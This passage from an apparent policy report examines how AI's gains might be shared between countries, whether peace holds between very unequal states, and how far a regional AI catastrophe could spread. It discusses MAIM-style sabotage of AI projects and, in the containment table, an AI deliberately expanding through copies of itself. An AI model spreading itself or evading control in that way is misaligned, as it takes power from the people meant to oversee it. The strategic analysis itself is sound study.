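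The simplest way to share the gains is to send money. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise, before anyone has a serious prospect of earning extremely large profits, to donate part of any such profits. The rates work like income tax brackets, but are based on profit relative to the size of the world economy.

| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Share donated |
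|---|---|
| First 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion ($24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, about a tenth of its profit. In a world economy of $120 trillion, roughly today's size, a company that earned $1 trillion would not reach the 20% bracket and would owe less than $9 billion.

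Under the Windfall Clause proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues, an AI company would sign a binding contract to donate part of any extremely large profits, at its shareholders' expense. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would distribute the money, and they worry that companies would use loopholes or creative accounting to avoid paying. They argue that the clause has advantages over a tax because one company can sign it without waiting for a political majority, and the money can cross borders, which tax revenue seldom does.

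A promise to share AI profits costs a company little only while enormous profits are unlikely. *The Windfall Clause* estimates that a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 gives up about $650 million in present value. At a 20% chance, the same promise would cost $13 billion. Companies can also undo such promises. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with the excess going to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

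### Taxes and shares

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main proposals for redistributing income once AI can do every job. In their model, nearly all income then goes to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots, because software can run on whatever hardware exists while hardware takes time to build. A tax on the use of AI models would therefore raise less and less. A tax on capital that paid for a basic income would keep working, and so would *universal basic capital*, which gives every person a share of the income from capital. These shares would have to be impossible to sell, because otherwise poor families would soon have none.

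Most of these proposals are for a single country, and they work badly for one that doesn't own the machines. Suppose the data centres and robots in an adopter country earn $100 billion a year and foreigners own 70% of them. Dividing the domestic owners' capital equally would give citizens only $30 billion a year to share. Growiec and colleagues point out that foreign ownership can even make a country look more equal, because its own rich people have less. They favour international coordination because foreign owners could move their capital if the government taxed them heavily.

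One proposal in their survey would make a company's contribution harder to avoid by basing it on sales in each country. If the adopter region spent $720 billion a year on the leader's AI, as in the earlier example, a 5% levy would raise $36 billion. The bypassed region would collect little because it buys little AI. The leader might also retaliate. Canada dropped its 3% tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

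A government could also buy shares in AI companies, much as Norway's oil fund already owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies. Its income would rise with the companies' profits, without any further decision by the leader. But paying each of the bypassed region's 4 billion people $100 a year would take $8 trillion of shares that paid 5% a year. A small shareholder also has little say in how a company behaves, and the leader could freeze the shares, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

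### Free models and lower prices

A developer that publishes its model weights pays for the training and gives up control of the model, since it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. Open release can help even people who never download a model. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that open models limit what the leading companies can charge, so users keep most of the gain. It lists a price of $1.15 per million output *tokens* (the word fragments that models produce) for MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open model, and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

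If competition cut the adopter region's $720 billion bill in the same proportion, the region would pay about $33 billion and save nearly four times the world's foreign aid. This overstates the likely effect, because the cheaper model is not as good, but competition could easily be worth more than any gift now on offer.

Developers have no obligation to keep releasing open models. Leicht thinks Chinese companies are already retreating from open release. He also expects the United States to oppose a steady supply of open models a few months behind its own, because those models would give every hostile group the same abilities and undercut American sales.

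### What the UN and others had delivered by late 2026

Governments have done the most work on funds for computing power and training, though the sums are small. In *Objective 5.9*, the UN asked the secretary-general only for "voluntary" ways to pay for AI capacity in developing countries. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, he suggested in his 2025 report bonds backed by later pledges, so that the money could be spent sooner, and debt relief for countries that commit to building AI capacity.

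In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, which the UN describes as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The fund is meant to cover skills and data as well as computing. If donors met the target and all the money went to computing, it would pay for about 6% of a one-gigawatt data centre at the $50 billion price used earlier.

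The UN's clearest results by late 2026 were advice and institutions, including a network for sharing AI training and a scientific panel of 40 experts. In November the panel reported in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* that tools designed for particular health and farming tasks had already brought documented benefits, but that access alone does not ensure a country benefits. One reason is language. Leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English but more than 60% of the time in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language, according to Khaleej Times' *61% of the world’s venture capital now goes to AI* (2026).

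China started its own World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, and *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports 29 signatory countries. The Gates Foundation, a private donor, has made one of the larger commitments. 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара* reports that it will spend $1 billion over two years on AI for health, education and farming in poorer places. The foundation and OpenAI have also jointly promised $50 million to train health workers in Rwandan clinics. These donors can stop when they like, and each decides what to fund.

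### Access in return for safety commitments

A country that leads in AI might share the technology in return for promises about safety. The usual precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, while the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate disarmament. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do.

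The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bound the weaker side, the states without nuclear weapons, more tightly. Inspectors check reactors in Japan, but they can't make the United States or Russia disarm. The treaty also failed to stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested one three years later.

Under an AI version, countries might agree not to train dangerous models and to guard against theft and misuse in exchange for access to the best models. Leicht describes a narrower bargain, in which foreign firms could use restricted models if they met American standards on cybersecurity and ties to China. The leader could enforce this by withdrawing its models, whereas a reactor stays in the country that bought it. The same power would leave the other countries unprotected if the leader broke its promise, unless they had something to withhold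 in return.

### Leicht's strategies for middle powers

Leicht's first choice is for middle powers to give American developers something they need. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he proposed *compute-for-access* deals. A country would offer a site and power for a large data centre within one to two years, and the developer would promise to make the same models available there as in the United States.

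He prefers deals with companies to deals with Washington, which he says brought food standards into technology talks with Britain. A company with contracts abroad would also have a reason to lobby for its foreign customers. He knew of no existing deal with such a guarantee.

The American government could still overrule the company. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was aimed at foreigners. Leicht dismissed it as a red herring because Americans had lost access to Fable 5 too, but that was a side effect.

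He also wants middle powers to hold on to what AI companies cannot easily replace, such as chip-making equipment, drug production and factories that can test new robot designs. He thinks governments should screen foreign buyers of such businesses, because the owners may sell too cheaply. He also thinks workers should be able to change jobs easily, with generous support while they do.

As a fallback, a group of democracies could build its own frontier model. Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years and expects the cost to rise by at least $100 billion with every six months of delay. The average of $125 billion a year is less than a fifth of what five American companies expected to spend on capital in 2026, based on the figure in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. The project would need about 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, which the United States could refuse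 to sell.

Leicht thinks this project probably won't happen. In an interview with Reed (2026), he says he would support middle powers building their own models only if cooperation with the United States failed and governments were willing to pay, although Reed introduces him as wanting them to do so.

The option he likes least is to shut out American AI and protect weaker domestic products. Japan and South Korea once protected their industries and later competed abroad, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. Ageing European countries that did the same would probably fall further behind each year.

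### How the sums compare with foreign aid

Foreign aid came to $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of donors' income, according to Knowledge4Policy's *OECD Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Aid fell by 23.1% in real terms that year, the largest annual fall on record, and the OECD (2026) projects a further 5.8% fall in 2026. The table shows what different sums would provide if all the money went to the bypassed region.

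| Source | Dollars a year | Per person in the bypassed region |
|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation's AI commitment | 0.5 billion | $0.13 |
| All foreign aid, 2025 | 174 billion | $44 |
| Foreign aid at the UN's old target of 0.7% of donors' income | 469 billion | $117 |
| Windfall Clause on a $5 trillion profit (2010 dollars) | 488 billion | $122 |
| A dollar a day for everyone in the region | 1,460 billion | $365 |

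A dollar a day would take more than eight times current aid but only about 1.2% of today's world output, so a much richer world could easily afford it.

### Why a leader would give

A leading region whose machines did nearly all its work might need little from other regions, and would then have little reason to keep paying. Most replies to this objection depend on acting early.

Middle powers could bargain while the leader still needs their chip equipment, minerals or customers. Under a plan published by Forethought, they would first keep as much economic and military leverage as they could while AI progress accelerated, chiefly by insisting on access to the best models. They would then use that leverage to ensure that the leader's superintelligence, once built, would refuse to help disempower them. This protection could outlast their leverage, but they would need some way to check what the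 AI had been trained to refuse.

*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that if the United States refused middle powers access to AI, they should be willing to stop supplying it with chips and turn to China. In *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj suggests pooling this leverage before anyone spends $500 billion on a model, since little would be lost if the coalition failed at that stage. The coalition would be hard to hold together, because countries on good terms with Washington could do better alone.

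Poorer countries have some leverage too. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and when it suspended exports in 2025, the price roughly doubled. In 2026 the country's foreign minister told the UN Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026). But some battery makers already do without cobalt, and AI could speed up the search for other substitutes.

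Fear of disorder might also persuade a leader to share AI's gains. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that people whose living standards don't fall are less likely to support drastic or violent responses to AI. This argument is more convincing within a country, where angry people can vote or riot, than between countries. A rich leader worried about migration or terrorism might spend the money on border defences instead.

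Finally, people might give because they think it right. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds an argument from fairness, that AI companies owe something because they profit from centuries of human work in their training data. Giving could matter even if the leader became no more generous. If donors' incomes rose tenfold and they still gave 0.26% of their income, aid would reach about $1.7 trillion a year, enough for the dollar a day. But donors gave much less in 2025, even though most of their economies were growing.

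## Whether peace holds between states of very unequal power

Trade, transfers and access deals all depend on peace between the leader and other countries. The years when one country pulls far ahead might be dangerous even if the unequal world that follows is calm. A government that expects to lose its power has a reason to fight while it can still win, but that reason usually disappears once the power is lost.

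### Why a declining state might attack

War is destructive, so some division of whatever two states are disputing would leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why they might fight anyway. One reason is that governments bluff about their strength or resolve and so misjudge each other. Another is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would prefer some deal to war, but one of them will later be able to profit by breaking it and no court can stop it.

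In a numerical example of how this can lead to war, two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year, and each values a payment next year at 0.9 of the same payment now. Holding the prize forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. War destroys 20% of that value and gives the winner the remaining 8. A state with a 0.6 chance of winning can therefore expect 4.8 from fighting now.

Suppose a state's rival is growing stronger. If the state waits, the most the rival can offer this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year on, the rival will offer only as much as the state could then get by fighting.

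| Chance of winning next year | 0.2 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prize this year | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Everything after that, valued today | 0.9 × 0.2 × 8 = 1.44 | 0.9 × 0.55 × 8 = 3.96 |
| Most it can get by waiting | 2.44 | 4.96 |
| Expected from fighting now | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Choice | Fights | Keeps the peace |

The rival would gladly promise more to avoid a war, but once it was stronger nothing would make it keep the promise.

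In this example the state fights if its chance of winning next year is below about 0.53. If its chance fell by 0.05 a year, from 0.6 to 0.2 over eight years, no single drop would make war worthwhile, although the state would end up as weak as after a sudden fall. A rival's slow rise is therefore much safer than a fast one.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, is more generous to the declining state and lets it keep whatever the two sides save by avoiding war. Waiting is then worth up to 4.24, which is still less than 4.8. He finds that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than the value that peace preserves. For very patient states the condition is

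Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the fall in the chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. When war destroys 20%, a fall of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If autonomous weapons made war less destructive, so that it cost only 5%, a fall of little more than 5 points would be enough.

A state whose chance of winning is already 0.05 can expect only 0.4 of one year's prize from fighting. Its rival can satisfy it with that amount, even if the weaker state's chance is about to fall to zero. If the chance stayed at 0.05, the weaker state would accept 4% of the prize every year. The model therefore predicts peace between very unequal states, but on terms that give the weaker one very little.

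### How well the argument fits

The declining state in Fearon's model fears the peace it will have to accept, not a later attack by its rival. The rival doesn't need bad intentions, since both sides know each other's aims perfectly and would like to avoid war.

German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army in roughly this way. Even without attacking, Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans and endangered Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks this made Berlin much more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war by itself. Power rarely shifts as fast as the model requires. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare".

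AI might produce such a shift. Even a leader that outgrew the rest of the world peacefully, as in Forethought's scenario, could give its rivals a reason to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would tempt states to attack. According to the newsletter Import AI, a later RAND paper on the same subject finds that the odds of an attack depend on what leaders believe about AI. Government advisers therefore face an awkward choice, since convincing officials that AI will transform the world could also convince them to start a war.

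An existing dispute could make it easier for states to act on such fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. In the four-region world, the danger would come mainly from states in the adopter region that still had strong armed forces. The bypassed region would have little to gain by attacking, but it could still suffer from a war between others.

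### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state could damage a rival's AI projects without fighting a full war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to do this if a rival seems close to gaining sole control of superintelligence. They call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Each side holds back from trying to gain dominance because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt.

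Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists steps that China might take against the United States, in order of severity. The least severe are cyberattacks on training runs and covert damage to cables or power connections, followed by assassinations of researchers and missile strikes on data centres. The most severe are nuclear attacks, including high-altitude explosions that would destroy electronics across the country.

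Today's data centres are vulnerable to such attacks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that the largest are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that protecting everything would slow a company down.

Critics doubt that any of this would deter a determined government. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a country which stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still steer the country away from the most dangerous methods, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human involvement. The threat would also force the country to spend money on protection instead of research.

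Another objection is that nobody knows which step should trigger an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that AI might improve itself within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years, and that vague threats can still deter. For example, the United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken the grid down. But the comparison is weakened by the fact that an attack on a power grid is visible, while AI research could speed up gradually without any obvious moment to act.

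The analogy with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large a prize would have to be to justify a nuclear first strike:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here I is the upfront cost, D the damage if the enemy can retaliate, and π the chance that the strike prevents retaliation. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile for any prize above about 12, while one with a 10% chance needs a prize above 910. The threat of retaliation thus makes waiting safe. In the paper's version of the AGI race, waiting isn't safe because the loser has no way to retaliate and ends up with almost nothing. The follower would also share the disaster if the leader lost control of its AI.

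Hendrycks and Khoja accept that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence. They compare it to attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, which aimed to stop a weapon before it existed. This makes MAIM closer to preventive war than its name suggests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence as an alternative to racing, but warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

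Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. They also imply a 17% chance that China would carry out the sabotage and the United States would not back down. Some of those cases would stop short of war, but 17% is a large risk for something meant to provide stability.

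Anyone who wants sabotage to remain possible should want data centres to be in remote places, where attacks would kill fewer people, and to have imperfect security, so that cyberattacks are enough. But people who want their own country to win have reason to want the opposite. A government would have to be very confident in its rival's restraint to leave its most valuable project exposed.

Some authors therefore propose alternatives to threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy would develop defences against an enemy's new weapons and make America's AI industry harder to disrupt. A country that expected to survive its rival's breakthrough would have less reason to use force to prevent it.

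### One dominant power

If the transition passed without a major war, it might lead to *unipolarity*, an international system with one state far stronger than any other. Political scientists developed theories of it after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that American dominance made the world more peaceful, because when the leader is far enough ahead, other states cannot hope to replace it and avoid provoking it. He also expected dominance to last, because a challenger in Europe or Asia would alarm its neighbours long before it could match the United States.

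Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) argues that wars can still happen when there is only one great power. It has no other great power to fight, but it can fight weaker states that defy it, and weaker states can fight one another. When the paper appeared, the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the end of the Cold War. Monteiro argues that a leader that tries to change the existing order frightens weaker states into resisting, and even one that defends the order will clash with some of them. If it withdraws, other states are left to settle their disputes by force.

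An AI leader that needed little from the bypassed region could plausibly withdraw from it. The region's people might then face wars between neighbours that no outside power cared to stop. But both theories rest on a single modern example, the United States, and an AI leader could be much further ahead than the United States was.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Between July 1945 and August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. This is the nearest historical case of one country holding a decisive new technology alone, and it did not lead to American domination of the world. The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe during those years and blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

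The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had about 50 bombs in mid-1948, none of them assembled, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. American officials also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. A state leading in AI might have far more usable power, which would test its restraint more.

Some people proposed using the American nuclear advantage while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons. In 1953, after the American monopoly had ended but before the Soviet Union had a large arsenal, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanent deterrence might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best moment.

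Powell uses Eisenhower's letter to illustrate that peace can also fail when a strong state could deter its enemy forever but finds the expense too high. In the earlier example, suppose a state already holds the whole prize and is sure to win a war. If deterrence costs 0.3 a year, peace is worth 10 − 3 = 7 to that state, while war would leave it with 8. So a dominant AI power that had to guard every data centre and cable against sabotage might decide that subduing the saboteurs would be cheaper.

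Eisenhower's administration formally rejected preventive war in 1954, which shows that a government can decline to exploit a lead. Most governments would not necessarily do so, and a dictatorship with the same lead might have chosen differently.

### Colonial conquest

The record of colonial conquest is much less reassuring. Europeans controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and about 84% in 1914. Steamboats, quinine against malaria and repeating rifles made conquest easier, especially in Africa. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army killed about 10,000 men and lost about 50.

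Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole control of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison is partly apt, but Hernán Cortés also relied on tens of thousands of local allies and on smallpox. Superior technology did not always decide wars in the nineteenth century either. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896.

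Colonial empires were stable for a while, but most of those in Africa lasted less than a century, and most ended after 1945, when weakened European governments faced nationalist movements and pressure from both superpowers. This suggests that very unequal power can lead to conquest and then a long peace under foreign rule, though the people ruled often lost their land and were subjected to forced labour.

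A state leading in AI that wanted a poor region's minerals but not its workers could probably lease a mine for less than it would cost to govern the surrounding country. Such leases are not always voluntary, though. In 1898, for example, Britain obtained a 99-year lease on Hong Kong's New Territories from a defeated China.

### Whether nuclear weapons still protect a weaker state

A nuclear-armed state far behind in AI might rely on its nuclear weapons for survival. Hendrycks and Khoja think that superintelligence could undermine this protection, for example through missile defences, new drones or devastating cyberweapons. They worry most about how quickly the leader in AI could invent and deploy one such weapon after another.

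Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. The rival can keep its launch systems off any network. A country leading in AI could try to block missile silos with swarms of tiny explosive drones, but it would probably miss some, and dozens of warheads might be left for retaliation.

The size of the arsenal makes a big difference. If each warhead has a 1% chance of surviving an attack and reaching its target, a state with 50 warheads, roughly North Korea's number, has about a 40% chance of landing at least one. With 600, roughly China's number in 2025, the chance is over 99%. These figures assume that the warheads survive or fail independently. A single flaw in the command system could disable all of them at once, so cyberweapons are a more serious worry than the figures might suggest.

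Nuclear weapons also protect against only some dangers. Russia's arsenal probably kept Western troops out of Ukraine after 2022, but it did not prevent sanctions, the freezing of Russian reserves or the supply of weapons to Ukraine. A nuclear state could similarly deter an invasion but still lose its export markets or its access to AI. Its leaders could hardly make a credible threat of nuclear war over the price of AI services.

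Most countries in a bypassed region would have no nuclear weapons. Their governments would have a stronger reason to acquire them as the leading state pulled ahead, particularly after seeing Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, give up his weapons programme in 2003 and lose power after a NATO intervention in 2011. The leading state might then attack to stop them. A nuclear exchange would also affect countries outside the conflict, since smoke from burning cities could cool the climate.

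### Migration, dependence and revolt

Even if governments stayed at peace, an unequal world would still have tensions, and migration is one likely source. In Gallup's surveys, about 16% of adults worldwide say they would like to move permanently to another country. If the same share of people in the bypassed region wanted to leave, they would number 640 million, more than the leader's entire population.

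Few people who say they want to emigrate ever do. About 304 million people, or 3.7% of the world's population, lived outside their country of birth in 2024. Emigration tends to rise as very poor countries become somewhat richer, because more people can afford the journey, so a modest rise in incomes in the bypassed region could increase migration. The leader would need foreign workers less than rich countries do today, and AI would make its borders easier to watch.

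Most people fleeing the stricken region would go to neighbouring countries. In 2024, about two thirds of refugees lived in countries next to their own, and nearly three quarters lived in low- and middle-income countries. A bypassed region that had neither caused the catastrophe nor gained from AI would then bear part of the burden.

Annexation has become rarer since 1945 but has not disappeared. The political scientist Dan Altman found that states now mostly try to seize small pieces of territory instead of whole countries. Small demands can still cause war, as they did in 1939 when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because its government expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Fearon adds that a small state may fight a war it expects to lose in order to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue, which is an exception to the prediction that very weak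 states stay at peace.

Dependence can also lead a weaker state to attack. Monteiro and Debs cite Dale Copeland's finding that trade supports peace only when states don't fear being cut off by their partners. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil until 1941. When it stopped, Japan attacked before its fuel ran out, even though the American economy was several times larger than its own. An adopter country whose hospitals and army relied on the leading country's AI might also attack when threatened with a cutoff, if it still had the means.

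Fearon's account of the 1991 Gulf War shows that the leading state can fear dependence too. In his view, the United States fought for Kuwait to stop Iraq from gaining enough control over oil to dictate terms. A poor country that held most of the world's supply of a metal needed for robots could likewise become a target because of its main source of bargaining power.

Revolt was the usual threat to empires. Ivan Arreguín-Toft found that the weaker side won about one in eight wars between very unequal sides from 1800 to 1849, but more than half from 1950 to 1998. Weaker sides often won by outlasting their opponents' willingness to lose soldiers. A leading state that fought with robots would lose few soldiers, so this advantage might disappear.

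Small groups could still carry out sabotage. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, one of the world's poorest countries, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023 and cut traffic through the Suez Canal by about half within months. Undersea cables and power lines are also vulnerable. If most people in a region had no share in the AI economy, many of them would have little to lose from damaging it.

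### What the leader's intentions decide

The danger of preventive war doesn't depend much on whether the leading state is aggressive, because a rival government can't base its security on the good intentions of whoever may be in charge there in ten years. But the leading state can reduce the danger by slowing its rise or giving away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, which made attacking the states that had gained first less worthwhile. The AI equivalent would be sharing models or computing power with the countries most likely to attack.

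After the transition, the treatment of weaker states depends far more on the leader's choices. Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let a country dominate others with negligible losses. A country with only a decisive advantage might leave its rivals alone because war would interrupt its growth and endanger its cities, but if its advantage were overwhelming, only its own restraint would protect them.

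The leader could try to guarantee that restraint in advance by building AI that refuses to help disempower other countries, a safeguard that middle powers might bargain for. Delaney suggests that such an AI could also block attempts to build a replacement without the safeguard, but he doubts that Washington would constrain itself that much. The leader would also have good reasons to keep its most powerful system secret, which would make the promise hard to verify.

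## How far a regional AI catastrophe would spread

In the four-region world, half a billion people suffer a catastrophe while everyone else escapes the worst of it. This is *regional containment*, in which a catastrophe's serious harm stays within the region where it began, even if other regions feel smaller effects such as higher prices. The likelihood of containment depends mostly on what could carry the harm across borders.

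| Channel | What carries the harm | How fast | What has stopped similar harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | It stays put | Distance, weak perpetrators |
| Computer networks | Malicious code, shared faulty software | Minutes to hours | Disconnection, different software |
| Trade and finance | Missing supplies, unpaid debts | Days to months | Other suppliers, savings, credit |
| Disease | Travellers | Days by air, weeks by sea | Quarantine, vaccines |
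| War | Weapons, alliances, smoke | Minutes to years | Deterrence, distance from the fighting |
| Deliberate expansion by an AI | Copies of the AI, people and machines it directs | Unknown | No real precedent |

One disaster can use several channels. A war would also interrupt trade, for example, and its refugees could carry disease.

### Twenty links

Suppose the stricken region has 20 links to the rest of the world, such as air routes, cables and banks, and each has a 5% chance of carrying the catastrophe abroad. If the links are independent, the chance that none of them does is

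0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a regional catastrophe could spread through 20 independent links, each with a 5% chance of transmitting it, the chance of containment would be 36%. That chance would be 82% if the risk per link were 1%, and 12% if it were 10%. At 5% per link, closing half of the links would raise the chance of containment from 36% to 60%.

The links are probably not independent, because the nature of the disaster affects all of them at once. A disease that people can pass on before they feel ill, for example, is hard to stop at every airport. Suppose that nine disasters in ten are mild and have a 1% chance of crossing each link, while the tenth is severe and has a 41% chance. The average is still 5%, but containment now holds about 74% of the time. A severe disaster is almost never contained and crosses about eight links on average. Assuming independence therefore underestimates both the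 chance of containment and how far a disaster spreads when containment fails.

The model also leaves out what happens after the first link fails. Governments could close the other links, but the harm could also spread from the first country it reached. Nobody has measured the 5% figure, which would differ greatly between a computer worm and a famine.

### Disasters that stay where they start

Some disasters stay local. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, nearly all of whom lived nearby. An AI that mismanaged a chemical plant or a dam could do similar harm without endangering another country. If an accident released material into the wind, the harm could spread further, as fallout from Chernobyl did in 1986.

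A faction that used AI to seize a country might also do most of its harm at home. With automated police and drones, it would not have to worry about soldiers refusing orders. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million of its roughly 8 million people. They also raided Vietnamese villages, and Vietnam invaded and removed them. But the great majority of the dead were in Cambodia, partly because the country was too poor and weak to do as much harm abroad. A faction that seized the country leading in AI would be able to do much more harm beyond its borders.

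### Worms and faulty updates

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but was meant to paralyse Ukrainian banks, firms and government offices. According to *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), it entered through a hacked accounting program that Ukrainian firms used for their taxes. It then spread between computers on its own, using a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had already published a fix for the flaw this tool exploited, but NotPetya could collect passwords from an unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones. Multinational companies caught it through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

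Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) reported NotPetya infections in Ukraine and 64 other countries. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* reported that Microsoft's later data showed fewer than 20,000 infected machines, more than 70% of them in Ukraine. That count probably missed many machines, since the Danish company Maersk, which had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity according to Columbia SIPA (2022), reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, though some of these may have been precautions. So NotPetya is weaker evidence for containment than the 70% figure suggests.

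NotPetya's design limited the damage, because by default it had 60 minutes to spread before the computer restarted, after which it could not run again. Some companies also protected themselves by disconnecting. Microsoft had seconds to decide and cut all of Ukraine off from its network, a company executive recalled in IT Pro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, compared with $400 million at FedEx, partly because WPP had never fully integrated its systems. But SiliconANGLE's *New ransomware attack quickly spreads to 65 countries* (2017) reported that NotPetya had no "kill switch" like that of WannaCry, a worm that had spread worldwide a few weeks earlier. Attackers who used AI to write a worm might leave out the time limit too.

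Software can also fail in many countries at once without anything spreading between them. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

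The damage depended on who used CrowdStrike. By that afternoon, airlines had cancelled nearly 9% of American flights and 4.6% of flights worldwide (Business Travel News, *Severe Technical Issue Disrupts Flights Globally*), which implies a little over 3% outside the United States. An earlier count in International Airport Review listed 512 cancellations in the United States, 92 in Germany, 56 in India, 45 in Italy and 21 in Canada. Users sent 311,000 outage reports to the website Downdetector, including 58,000 from the United States, 26,000 from Britain and 20,000 from India (Michigan Public, 2024). Britain had about twice as many reports per person as the United States, though this also reflects how many people know the website.

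The 2024 CrowdStrike outage hardly affected China. Windows accounted for about 87% of the personal computers shipped there the year before, but Chinese companies barely used CrowdStrike, as NBC Chicago's *Here’s why China was largely unaffected by Friday’s IT outage* (2024) explains. Russia and Iran, which sanctions had cut off from American technology companies, reported no disruption. A fault in Windows itself would probably have affected China as much as any other country.

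*Software is infrastructure* (2025) compares the CrowdStrike failure to a later one at Google Cloud, where a single policy update caused errors for customers around the world. If hospitals in 50 countries used the same AI model, a bad update or a hidden flaw could likewise harm patients in all of them on the same day, however well those countries guarded their borders.

### Losses through trade and finance

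NotPetya also caused losses for the customers of the companies it hit. The eight large companies in the study by Crosignani and colleagues reported losses of about $1.8 billion in total. Their customers around the world, whose own computers the attack had not hit, lost an estimated $7.3 billion, about four times as much. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most.

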